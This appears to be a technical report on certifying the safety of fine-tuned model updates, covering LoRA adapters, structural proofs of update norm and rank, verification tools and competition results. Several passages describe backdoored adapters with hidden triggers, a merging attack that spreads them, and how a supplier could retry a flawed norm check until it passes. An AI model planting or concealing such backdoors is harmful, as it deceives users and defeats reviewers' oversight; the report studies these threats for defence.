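# Certifying the Safety of a Model Change from Its Weights Alone

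## What it means to certify a change from weights

Certifying a model change from its weights means examining the numbers stored in a modified neural network to establish that it still meets a stated requirement, without running it on sample inputs. The problem arises because most people who use a neural network don't train it from scratch. They alter an existing model, or download someone else's alteration, and then have to decide whether the result is still safe to use.

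### Weights, updates and adapters

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix W, a bias vector b and an activation function f. Given an input x, the layer computes f(Wx + b) and passes the result to the next layer. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The entries of W and b are the network's weights, or parameters. The architecture is the number of layers, their sizes and their activation functions. Together, the weights and architecture determine the output for every input.

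Two small networks in Bollig's notes show that a network's weights can reveal errors that a few tests miss. Both have two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. In the first, every weight is 0, 1 or −1, and the network returns exactly the larger input. In the second, the weights are numbers such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is hard to tell what the network computes. Inputs of 3 and 2 give 3.049, 4 and 9 give 9.026, and 4 and 93 give 92.79. Someone who saw only those three results would guess that this network also finds the larger input, give or take some rounding. Arithmetic on the weights shows, without further tests, that when the first input is 0 and the second is positive, the output is 0.9972 times the second input, plus 0.07. For large inputs the error therefore keeps growing, and it reaches about 2.7 at an input of 1,000.

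Training sets the weights by adjusting them in many small steps to fit a body of data. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a smaller and more specialised body of data. The base model is the network before the change, and the updated model is the network after it. The update, written Δ, is the updated weights minus the base weights. This definition doesn't depend on how the weights were changed, so it also covers editing a few weights by hand.

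Many people fine-tune large language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights frozen. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) gives the arithmetic. For a d by k weight matrix W, training produces two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where r is much smaller than d and k. The layer then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx, so the update to W is Δ = BA. The rank of Δ, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change the layer's output, is at most r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 LoRA update requires storing only 131,072 numbers.

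The file that holds these thin matrices is called a LoRA adapter. In November 2026, Kliukovkin surveyed 7,051 public adapters for seven widely used base models and found a median rank of 16. The median file for a base model with eight billion weights took up 160 MiB.

### Why judge an update before running it

Adapters are cheap to make and easy to share. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a public repository for models and adapters, reported that it hosted more than two million public models in 2025. People had built over 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, which pushes developers to update often.

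The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adapters circulate without any institutional review. Kliukovkin examined 62 systems for running many variants of one base model and found none that deals with admitting untrusted adapters. In the November census, 1% of adapters drew 30% of downloads, so one bad adapter that becomes popular could reach a large share of users.

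The main security worry is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adapter that makes a model output "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf" and behave normally otherwise. A tester who does not know the trigger may run thousands of prompts and see nothing wrong. The fine-tuning survey describes an attack called LoRATK, in which the attacker trains one malicious adapter and spreads its backdoor by merging it with other people's useful adapters, with no further training. The merged adapter keeps both the useful skill and the backdoor.

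*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) considers a team that has a base model it trusts, an update from an outside supplier, and a brief of a few sentences on what the update is supposed to change. The team must decide whether the update does anything relevant to security that the brief does not cover, such as making generated code contact a different host from the one the task names. Tests show the model's behaviour only on the inputs tested. The weights behind a hidden effect are in the file whatever the input, so someone analysing the file might find them without knowing the trigger, though the paper's own method fails on LoRA adapters.

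An update can make a model less safe even when the supplier is honest. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that well-meant fine-tuning can make a model forget earlier skills or drift away from its safety training. Fully re-evaluating the model after every update would catch some of these changes, but this is often too expensive or too slow, and sometimes the original data are no longer available.

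### Structure is easier to check than behaviour

A structural property is a fact about the numbers in the weights or the update. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) uses three: the norm of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), its rank, and the number of entries that changed. A behavioural property is a fact about the function the network computes, for example that its output is never negative.

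Anyone who holds both sets of weights can compute the structural properties directly, but these do not determine the behavioural ones. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, y = wx, with w = 1, and y must be at least x whenever x is between 0 and 1. Raising w to 1.1 meets the requirement and lowering it to 0.9 violates it, even though both updates have the same norm (0.1), rank (1) and number of changed entries (1). Shang and colleagues state explicitly that their method enforces a declared limit on the update and does not guarantee that the resulting model behaves well.

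### A behavioural claim needs a specification

A specification states precisely what behaviour is required and for which inputs. It cannot be read from the weights, because they determine what the network does, while whether that is acceptable depends on what somebody wanted. For example, an update that makes generated code contact a new host meets the brief if the brief asks for this, but the same update is an attack under a different brief.

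Some requirements are easy to state mathematically. Bollig lists several, including robustness (small changes to an input do not change its classification), fairness (a loan decision does not change when only sensitive features such as gender change) and equivalence (two networks give the same answer on every input in a set). Other requirements are hard to state this way. Specifying that an image classifier is correct about dogs would require a mathematical definition of which images show a dog, and with such a definition the network would probably be unnecessary.

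The set of inputs that a requirement should cover, such as all realistic images, usually has no exact definition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to require the property to hold in a small region around each training example. A proof then covers only those regions, and an attacker could put a trigger in the space between them.

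A reviewer can turn the requirement "the output stays below 1" into a specification by naming the inputs: for every x in the set X, y < 1. This specification contains only numbers and sets of numbers, and "the model is not deceptive" can't be written that way. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Applying this definition requires knowing what the model believes and what it is aiming at. They argue that for current language models these facts are hard to establish and may not even be determinate.

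It can be unclear whether a backdoored model is deceiving its users or carrying out a conditioned reflex, like an opossum that plays dead, because the output can be identical either way. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to ask what the model would have done if it had held different beliefs about its audience.

One response is to define deception without referring to intentions. *AI Deception* (2025) counts behaviour as deceptive if it produces false beliefs in a receiver and leads to results that serve the system's objectives, whatever goes on inside the system. This helps, but the definition still depends on the receiver's beliefs and a benefit to the system, neither of which is an output of the network. A static check, which uses the weights and a specification but no sampled inputs, would need a mathematical model of both.

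*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks safety specifications by level, from no specification, through natural-language rules that a black-box AI system interprets, to hand-written formal statements. Limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise are at level 3, and comprehensive ones that take substantial effort are at level 6. The paper also notes that general-purpose assistants may need specifications that invoke broad definitions of harm, which are among the harder ones to formalise. A reviewer can instead certify a narrower property, such as "the model never outputs this string", but the certificate then covers only that property, and a person must still judge whether the model is "not deceptive".

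### How strong the claim is

The methods for judging an update produce claims of very different strength, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The strongest certificate is a proof that covers every input in a set. In its standard form, it proves that the output f(x) lies in an allowed set O for all x in an input set I. A valid proof has no exceptions in that set, so if the input set includes the inputs that contain a trigger, the proof covers the triggered behaviour too.

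A weaker claim allows some failures and bounds how common they are. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) defines a version in which the property must hold on at least a proportion p of the input set, measured by volume. This is still proved, without sampling. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bound the average error over a distribution of inputs that they can know only through a sample, so their bound has a confidence level. If the error on each input lies between 0 and 1, they subtract a safety margin of √(ln(1/β)/2N) from the allowed average error, where N is the number of independent samples and β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 samples and β = 0.01, the margin is about 0.015, so certifying an average error of at most 5% with 99% confidence requires an average error on the sample of at most about 3.5%.

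The 5% is how often the model may fail, and the 1% is the chance that the certificate is wrong. Neither offers much protection against a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one ordinary input out of ten million, a model that fails every time the trigger appears can still have an average failure rate far below 5%.

A classifier's score is weaker still. The backdoor detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues gives each adapter a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a threshold. It made no mistakes on test sets of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. This result measures its accuracy on adapters similar to those it was trained on, but does not prove that it will classify any given new adapter correctly. The researchers assume an attacker who does not adapt to the detector and leave open how well it would work against one who does.

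The last kind of claim is a description of the change. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe in ordinary language how fine-tuning changed it. Unlike the other claims, a description can point to a problem that no one had thought to specify. It can also be wrong or leave out what matters most, and it comes with no bound on how often this happens.

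A certificate is evidence that guarantees a stated property under stated assumptions. Only a proof, or a probability bound with its assumptions stated, qualifies. Scores and descriptions can help a reviewer decide where to look.

Two further terms, "sound" and "complete", describe the methods that produce certificates. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) considers methods that return "holds", "violated" or "unknown" for a given property. A method is sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property fails. Usage varies a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), for instance, also requires a sound method's counterexamples to be genuine, and uses the separate label "probably sound" for some probabilistic methods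 that are not sound in general.

Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, since a method that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete. For safety decisions, an unsound method can let a dangerous update through, while an incomplete one delays some harmless updates. Methods that are both sound and complete exist in principle for some networks. Bollig shows that an algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network meets a specification that uses only linear arithmetic and logic, although Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, rules out any such algorithm for programs in general.

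### What "weights alone" can mean

On the strictest reading, the check only computes statistics of the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take the update to four matrices in one layer, extract five statistics from each, and base the verdict on those 20 numbers, without running the model. The detector still depends on outside information, since it must first learn from 500 adapters labelled clean or poisoned. Such a method can answer a structural question exactly, but it gives only a score for a behavioural question, because the 20 numbers are computed without reference to any model input.

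A wider reading allows reasoning about inputs as long as none are sampled. The specification defines a set of inputs, such as all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, and the method works out what the weights do to the whole set at once. One such technique, bound propagation, passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Most proofs that hold for every input are of this kind.

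The loosest reading of "weights alone" allows data to be used in building the certificate but not in checking an update against it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use data from the original task to compute a locally invariant domain, a region of weight settings around the base model that are all certified to meet the specification. In the simplest case the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, and checking an update means confirming that every updated weight lies within its limits. The person checking needs no data and does not have to know how the supplier produced the update. But the guarantee depends on the quality of the data used to compute the region, so anyone who distrusts that data has reason to doubt that this counts as certification from weights alone.

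### A toy network

A network small enough to work through by hand makes it easier to compare these methods. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and it computes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2

The specification requires y to be at least 0 for every permitted pair of inputs. An update raises the weight on x1 in h1 from 1 to 1.1, so that h1 becomes ReLU(1.1x1 + x2), and leaves everything else unchanged. Δ is structurally small, with one nonzero entry, norm 0.1 and rank 1. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, the base model outputs 1 and the updated model outputs 1.05. Both values meet the specification, but this checks only one of the infinitely many points in the input square. The remaining questions are whether the updated network keeps y at or above 0 on the whole square, and whether someone who has only the weights and the specification can prove it.

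## Certifying the size and shape of the change

The toy update has norm 0.1, rank 1 and one changed entry. A supplier can prove such facts about an update without revealing the weights. Drawing conclusions from these facts about what the updated network does is much harder.

### Proving that nothing changed

The simplest certificate covers an update of zero. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string. If the hash of a downloaded model matches the one its developer published, the weights are identical to the last bit. The two networks then compute the same function, so whatever reviewers have established about the base model carries over. (Whether the system that answers users actually runs those weights is a separate problem.)

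A hash can show that a model's weights have changed, but not how. Shang and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish a rank-8 LoRA update from an arbitrary modification, because altering one weight changes the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model.

A reviewer with both the old and new weights can measure the update directly, but a supplier may want to keep the new weights private. Shang and colleagues designed succinct model difference proofs, which show that a hidden update stays within a declared limit.

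### Proving a limit on a hidden update

The developer of the base model publishes a commitment to the old weights, and the supplier publishes one to the new weights. A commitment prevents its owner from changing the weights afterwards and hides them from everyone else. The reviewer sets a limit on the difference between the two sets of weights, and the supplier proves that the difference is within that limit. The proof should be "zero-knowledge", meaning that it reveals nothing else about the weights, and it should be far shorter than the weights.

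To check the norm, the supplier multiplies each entry of Δ by a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds the results to get a sum z. The average of z² over all choices of signs equals the squared norm of Δ, so large updates tend to give large sums. The supplier repeats this with m independent sets of signs and proves that every sum lies between −τ and τ, where τ is a threshold somewhat above the declared limit ε. The signs come from hashing the commitments and the other messages, so the supplier cannot simply pick convenient ones.

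The rank check turns Δ into a polynomial in two variables, with the entry in row i and column j as the coefficient of XⁱYʲ (counting from zero). A matrix has rank at most r exactly when its polynomial is a sum of r products f(X)g(Y). For example, the 2 by 2 matrix of ones has rank 1, and its polynomial 1 + X + Y + XY factors into (1 + X)(1 + Y). The 2 by 2 identity matrix has rank 2, and its polynomial 1 + XY cannot be written as a single product f(X)g(Y). The supplier commits to the factors, and the check compares Δ's polynomial with the sum of their products at one random point. If the rank is too high, these are different polynomials of low degree, which rarely agree at a random point. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and arithmetic modulo a 256-bit prime, the chance of a false pass is below 2⁻²⁴³.

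The sparsity check is similar. The supplier commits to a list of at most k changes. The check then multiplies each weight by a random number and compares the sum before and after the update. If the supplier left any change off the list, the difference between the two sums will almost certainly not match the listed changes.

Shang and colleagues measured these resource requirements for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. For comparison, they also used Groth16, a general-purpose proof system, to check the sum of squared entries directly.

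| Check | Proof size | Time to verify | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, 40 random sums | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19 s |
| Rank at most 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 29 s |
| At most 100 changed entries | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49 s |
| Norm, with Groth16 | 192 bytes | 3.2 ms | about 11 hours |

They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, using rank-8 LoRA, and divided it into 73 blocks. Their policy limited 48 attention matrices to rank 8, 24 feedforward blocks to a norm of 3.0, and the token embedding to 200 changed entries. The whole proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the raw weight difference. Verifying it took 10.5 milliseconds and producing it took 6.2 minutes on one processor core. When they tightened the rank limit to 4, the check rejected every attention matrix.

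These figures come from a Python prototype that only simulates the polynomial commitments, so they indicate how the scheme scales but don't measure a finished cryptographic system. The layers without LoRA changed by 0.3 to 2.9 in norm, which is puzzling because LoRA normally leaves those layers frozen.

### An error in the norm proof

The soundness argument for the norm check contains a mistake. The theorem states that an accepted update has norm at most (1 + γ)ε, except with probability δ. With the prototype's values, m = 40 and δ = 0.005, the factor 1 + γ is about 1.35. Proving the theorem requires showing that a larger update will probably push at least one sum past τ.

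The lemma that Shang and colleagues use gives only an upper bound on the chance of a large sum. For an update of norm N, |z| exceeds t with probability at most 2exp(−t²/2N²). Small updates therefore rarely produce large sums, so honest suppliers pass. But the lemma does not show that large updates often produce large sums, and the proof sketch wrongly uses it as a lower bound on the chance of exceeding τ. The full proof in the appendix does not fix this. It cites the same lemma to claim that |z| stays below τ with probability at most 2exp(−τ²/2N²), a bound that weakens as the update gets larger.

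The mistake has practical consequences. The threshold formula, τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)), gives about 4.4ε. If an update of norm 1.5ε is spread evenly over many entries, each sum behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation 1.5ε and exceeds 4.4ε about 0.3% of the time, so all 40 sums pass about 87% of the time. Shang and colleagues report that the prototype rejected such updates in 498 of 500 trials, which the stated threshold cannot explain. A threshold of about 2.3ε would give that rejection rate, but it would also reject roughly 16% of honest updates of norm 0.8ε, the size in their scaling tests, and they report no rejections in 500 honest trials.

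A weaker guarantee does hold. *Probability Mass of Rademacher Sums Beyond One Standard Deviation* (Dvořák and Klein, 2021) proves that a sum of fixed numbers with random signs is at least one standard deviation above zero with probability at least 6/64, and by symmetry the same holds below zero. The standard deviation of z is the norm of Δ. So if the norm exceeds τ, each sum has at least a 3/16 chance of breaking the limit, and all 40 pass with probability at most (13/16)⁴⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Passing the check therefore certifies a norm of at most 4.4ε. For the GPT-2 feedforward blocks, where the declared limit was 3.0, this bound is about 13.

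Even a probability of 1 in 4,000 is too high when the signs come from a hash, because a supplier who fails can seal the same weights again with fresh randomness, get new signs and retry in private until the proof passes. Using about 430 sums would bring the probability below 2⁻¹²⁸ but make the proof roughly ten times as long. A reviewer who needs the exact norm can demand the Groth16 proof, which takes the supplier 11 hours per matrix. The rank and sparsity arguments do not use the faulty step, and I see no comparable gap in them.

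### Whether arbitrary updates need long proofs

Shang and colleagues also argue that short proofs are possible only because the update has some structure. They claim that if an update may change a fixed fraction of the n weights in any pattern, a proof secure even against a supplier with unlimited computing power must have a length proportional to n.

They argue by reduction. Alice holds the old weights and Bob holds the new ones. If short proofs existed, Alice could send one to Bob, who would learn whether the weights differ in at most t places or in at least 3t. This would supposedly contradict a known theorem about how many bits Alice must send. But Alice needs both sets of weights to produce the proof, and she has only one. The theorem also concerns a harder task, distinguishing n/2 − √n differences from n/2 + √n. *The One-Way Communication Complexity of Hamming Distance* (Jayram, Kumar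 and Sivakumar, 2008) proves the theorem for that task and notes that a constant-factor gap, such as t against 3t, takes only a constant number of bits.

So the sketch does not establish the claim. Even if the claim were true, it would matter little in practice, because a reviewer can usually assume that the supplier has limited computing power. Under that assumption, Groth16 already gives 192-byte proofs for any limit expressible as an arithmetic circuit, and the obstacle is the time needed to produce them.

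### Rounding can destroy low rank

Because the rank check is exact, rounding could make an honest supplier fail a rank-8 check. A LoRA update BA has rank at most r in exact arithmetic, but suppliers often merge the adapter, which means that they compute W + BA and store the result in the base model's number format. This rounds each entry separately, which can raise the rank of the update. Suppose, for example, that the format holds only whole numbers and the update is the rank-1 matrix with rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.36). After rounding, the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the rank is 2.

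Rounding can change most of an update. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, merged a small LoRA update into a language model with 120 billion weights. BF16, a common 16-bit format, rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight, so only 2.6% of the entries moved and 34% of the update's norm remained. The cosine similarity between the stored change and the trained one was about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction. In a release of the same model that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit formats, 93% of the norm was lost. Merging thus makes an update sparser but does not guarantee that its rank stays low. The result is also not sparse enough for a strict limit, since 2.6% of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is about 436,000 entries.

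Researchers who need the rank of a stored update usually estimate it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) looks for a large gap between successive singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each independent direction. Shang and colleagues used a similar analysis and found an "effective rank" of exactly 8 in GPT-2's attention layers. There could also be many tiny singular values left over from rounding, which an exact check would count. Because the prototype simulates its polynomial commitments, the experiment does not show whether the real check would accept merged weights.

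A supplier could avoid the problem by committing to the unmerged matrices B and A, whose shapes limit the rank of the update. But the certificate would then cover the unmerged model, which can behave differently from the merged one. In *Sol-H3* (2026), merging adapters into the BF16 weights of a video model changed its predictions by a relative error of 35%, measured against the model with separate adapters. The error was 6% when the merged weights stayed in a 32-bit format. The supplier could instead prove that the stored update equals a low-rank matrix plus a remainder of small norm, but this would need a sound norm check.

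Limits on the rank of the weight change suit LoRA but not fine-tuning in general. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compares the weights of two public models before and after full fine-tuning and finds that nearly all the weight differences have full or nearly full rank.

### From the size of an update to its effect

A norm limit does imply something about behaviour, because a small change to the weights can move the output only so far. Suppose that one layer changes, and let z be the vector that enters it. The layer's result, before the activation function, shifts by Δz, and the length of this shift is at most ‖Δ‖‖z‖. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. Each later weight matrix can increase it by at most its operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. So:

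change in output ≤ ‖Δ‖ × ‖z‖ × (product of the operator norms of the later layers)

The factor that multiplies ‖Δ‖ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast an output can change as another quantity varies. If several layers change, a reviewer can swap in the new layers one at a time and add up the bounds for each swap.

In the toy network, ‖Δ‖ is 0.1. The input has length at most √2, since both coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The only later layer has weights 1 and −1, so its operator norm is also √2. The bound is 0.1 × √2 × √2 = 0.2. The true change is 0.1 times x1, because h1 is never negative and ReLU doesn't change it, so the maximum is 0.1. The bound is twice as large because it also covers updates that use both inputs and affect both hidden units, while this one uses only x1 and affects only h1.

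Overestimating by a factor of two would be tolerable, but the overestimate can compound with depth. If 30 layers follow the change and each has operator norm 3, their product is 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. For an update of norm 0.1 acting on a vector of length 1, the bound is then about 2 × 10¹³, which is too large to rule out anything of interest. To grow that much, a real signal would have to line up with the direction that each layer stretches most.

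Multiplying the later matrices together before taking the norm can tighten the bound for a network without activation functions, but with ReLU the result may not be a valid bound. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) returns the absolute value of x, yet the product of its weight matrices is zero.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to bound because self-attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs stay within a bounded region (*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, 2025). *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) addresses this by using the weight norms to bound the size of the activations layer by layer, then using those bounds to calculate a Lipschitz bound for each block. The calculation needs no sampled inputs, but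 it still multiplies worst-case bounds together.

In practice, a small norm is also weak evidence of a small effect. Sandha and colleagues released a BF16 model in which the norm of the stored change is about 0.003% of the norm of the weights they adapted. The change raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step command-line work, from 60.7 to 69.1. They had trained the update to be small and effective, and an attacker could try to do the same. Counting changed entries is no safer, because altering one weight in a specially built network can switch on an arbitrary function.

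### How large an update must be to change an answer

The reverse question is how small an update can be and still alter an output. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, answer it exactly for a change to one layer. For a single input, let z again be the vector that enters the layer, and let m be the change in the layer's output that would produce the desired final output. The smallest update Δ that satisfies Δz = m is mzᵀ/‖z‖², and its norm is ‖m‖/‖z‖. This matrix has rank 1, so even the strictest useful rank limit would allow it.

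The result assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, so that the desired output corresponds to a definite shift m. ReLU layers meet this condition only in some regions. The formula also gives the smallest update that produces one prescribed output, but many other outputs would count as a changed answer. Except in the last layer, a smaller update might therefore change the answer by producing one of those outputs instead.

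Evans and Tanner also derive a more general bound for classifiers, which holds for any architecture and allows changes to every layer at once. For a fixed input, let the margin γ be the gap between the score of the correct class and the next-highest score, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the scores with respect to the weights. An update with norm below γ/(√2 L) cannot change the predicted class. The √2 appears because an update can lower one score while raising the other.

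In a small five-layer network, the minimum predicted by the exact formula was close to the norm of the smallest update that changed the class in training. The predicted minimum was 0.104 for the fourth layer, where the smallest successful update had a norm of 0.110. For the fifth layer, the figures were 0.105 and 0.112. No update below the predicted minimum changed the class in any layer.

The general bound was much more conservative on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which Evans and Tanner altered by setting its smallest weights to zero. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the bound guarantees the same predicted class for any update of norm below about 0.0032. The predicted class first changed when the update's norm reached 0.0914, about 29 times as large. Part of this gap exists because removing small weights is not the most damaging change of a given size,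 so the experiment does not show how loose the bound is in the worst case.

The figure of 0.0032 is not a certificate in the strict sense either. Evans and Tanner estimate L from the network's sensitivity at its current weights, using an iterative method that tends to approach the true value from below. An underestimate of L makes the safe region look larger than it is, and the sensitivity may also rise as the weights move. For Phi-2, a language model with 32 transformer blocks, they replace the exact formula with a local approximation. This approximation suggests that compressing weight matrices from rank 2,560 to about 1,900 would leave the outputs on their validation samples unchanged, while the more cautious bound allows compression only to about 2,100. They describe the approximation as a tool for analysing sensitivity, not a formal certificate.

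Each of these thresholds also applies to only one input. A guarantee for a whole set of inputs would need the smallest margin in the set, including on inputs that contain an unknown trigger. In the toy network, that margin is zero, because at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 the base model outputs 0, the lowest value that the specification allows. Raising the weight on x1 in h1 by 0.1 changes this output to 0.1, while lowering it by 0.1 changes the output to −0.1 and violates the specification. The two updates have identical structural properties, as in the one-weight network y = wx.

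## Proving what the updated network does on a set of inputs

A reviewer who has the updated weights can ignore the base model and try to prove that the updated network meets the specification. For the toy network, this means proving that y ≥ 0 for every input in the square. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It returns a proof, a counterexample (a permitted input that violates the specification) or "unknown".

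This approach needs only the weights from the supplier. But a small update is no easier to verify than a large one, because changing one weight means verifying the whole network again.

### Bounding the toy network

The simplest kind of bound propagation is interval bound propagation, which gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. The updated toy network has h1 = ReLU(1.1x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 − h2, which gives:

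- 1.1x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2.1, and so does h1.
- x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1.
- y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2.1 − 0 = 2.1.

These limits are sound, but they don't prove that y is at least 0. An output of −1 would require h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 for the same x1 and x2, but h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h2 is 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The intervals record each unit's range but not that both units depend on the same inputs. This causes a false alarm, an apparent violation that no real input produces. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods in this family can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason, although they work well in practice.

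Tracking how each unit depends on the inputs gives a better bound. A widely used method called CROWN encloses each unit between two linear functions instead of two constants. Replacing a function with simpler ones that enclose it is called relaxation. Here h1 equals 1.1x1 + x2 exactly, because the input to its ReLU is never negative. For h2, the input z to the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, where ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Substituting this upper bound for h2 gives y ≥ 0.6x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5, which is at least −0.5. This bound is half as far below zero as the previous one, but it still doesn't establish the sign of y.

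### Splitting the problem into cases

The remaining error comes from h2, whose ReLU can receive a number of either sign. The verifier can treat the two signs separately:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = 0.1x1 + 2x2.
- If x1 ≤ x2, then h2 = 0 and y = 1.1x1 + x2.

Both expressions are nonnegative for nonnegative inputs, so the updated network meets the specification on the whole square. If the supplier had instead lowered the weight to 0.9, the first case would give y = −0.1x1 + 2x2, which violates the specification at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where y = −0.1. The structural checks could not detect this violation.

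Some ways of splitting do not work. Suppose the verifier cuts the input square into smaller squares and applies interval bounds to each. In the corner square of side s at the origin, h1 lies between 0 and 2.1s and h2 between 0 and s, so the lower bound on y is −s, which stays negative however small the square becomes. The true minimum in that corner is exactly 0, so any looseness in the bound makes it negative.

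Branch and bound applies case splitting to large networks. The verifier first computes a quick bound for the whole problem and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the problem in two and repeats these steps on each part, stopping on any part it has proved. For a ReLU network this method is complete, apart from rounding errors, because eventually every ReLU's input has a fixed sign and only linear problems remain. But n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, and since the problem is NP-complete, no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

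A verifier that never splits is faster, but it leaves more questions unanswered. A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and an optimised version of it, with no branching. In a 2026 competition it proved 120 of 121 provable properties of malware classifiers. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it proved only 54 of the 139 that the best tools proved. (SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a GPU, so branching may not explain the whole difference.)

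### What the best tools can verify

Researchers have held VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the previous year's main track had 16 benchmarks and that seven tools finished.

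A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs, won in both years. In 2026 it scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400 and solved 3,164 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it received no penalties in the main track. PyRAT was third with 1,813.6.

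The results of α,β-CROWN on five benchmarks show how little size has to do with difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
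| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify them, some instances took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per instance.

These scores measure how well the tools perform, but a tool can earn a point without proving its answer. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they count "holds" as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. Its developer states that its "holds" answers are unsound, yet it received full marks on two benchmarks.

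The rule matters most for the vision transformers. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark's designers had already removed most instances with known counterexamples, so a false report that a property holds would probably go unnoticed. On another benchmark, ACT received penalties on seven of the eight false properties. Its 200 reported proofs are therefore weak evidence that the transformers' properties hold.

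Even sound methods can have faulty implementations. The winner received one penalty, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where standard searches tend to miss them. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs of their "holds" answers. Another program could then check the proof, so a reviewer would no longer have to trust the verifier.

### Why the input set matters more than the parameter count

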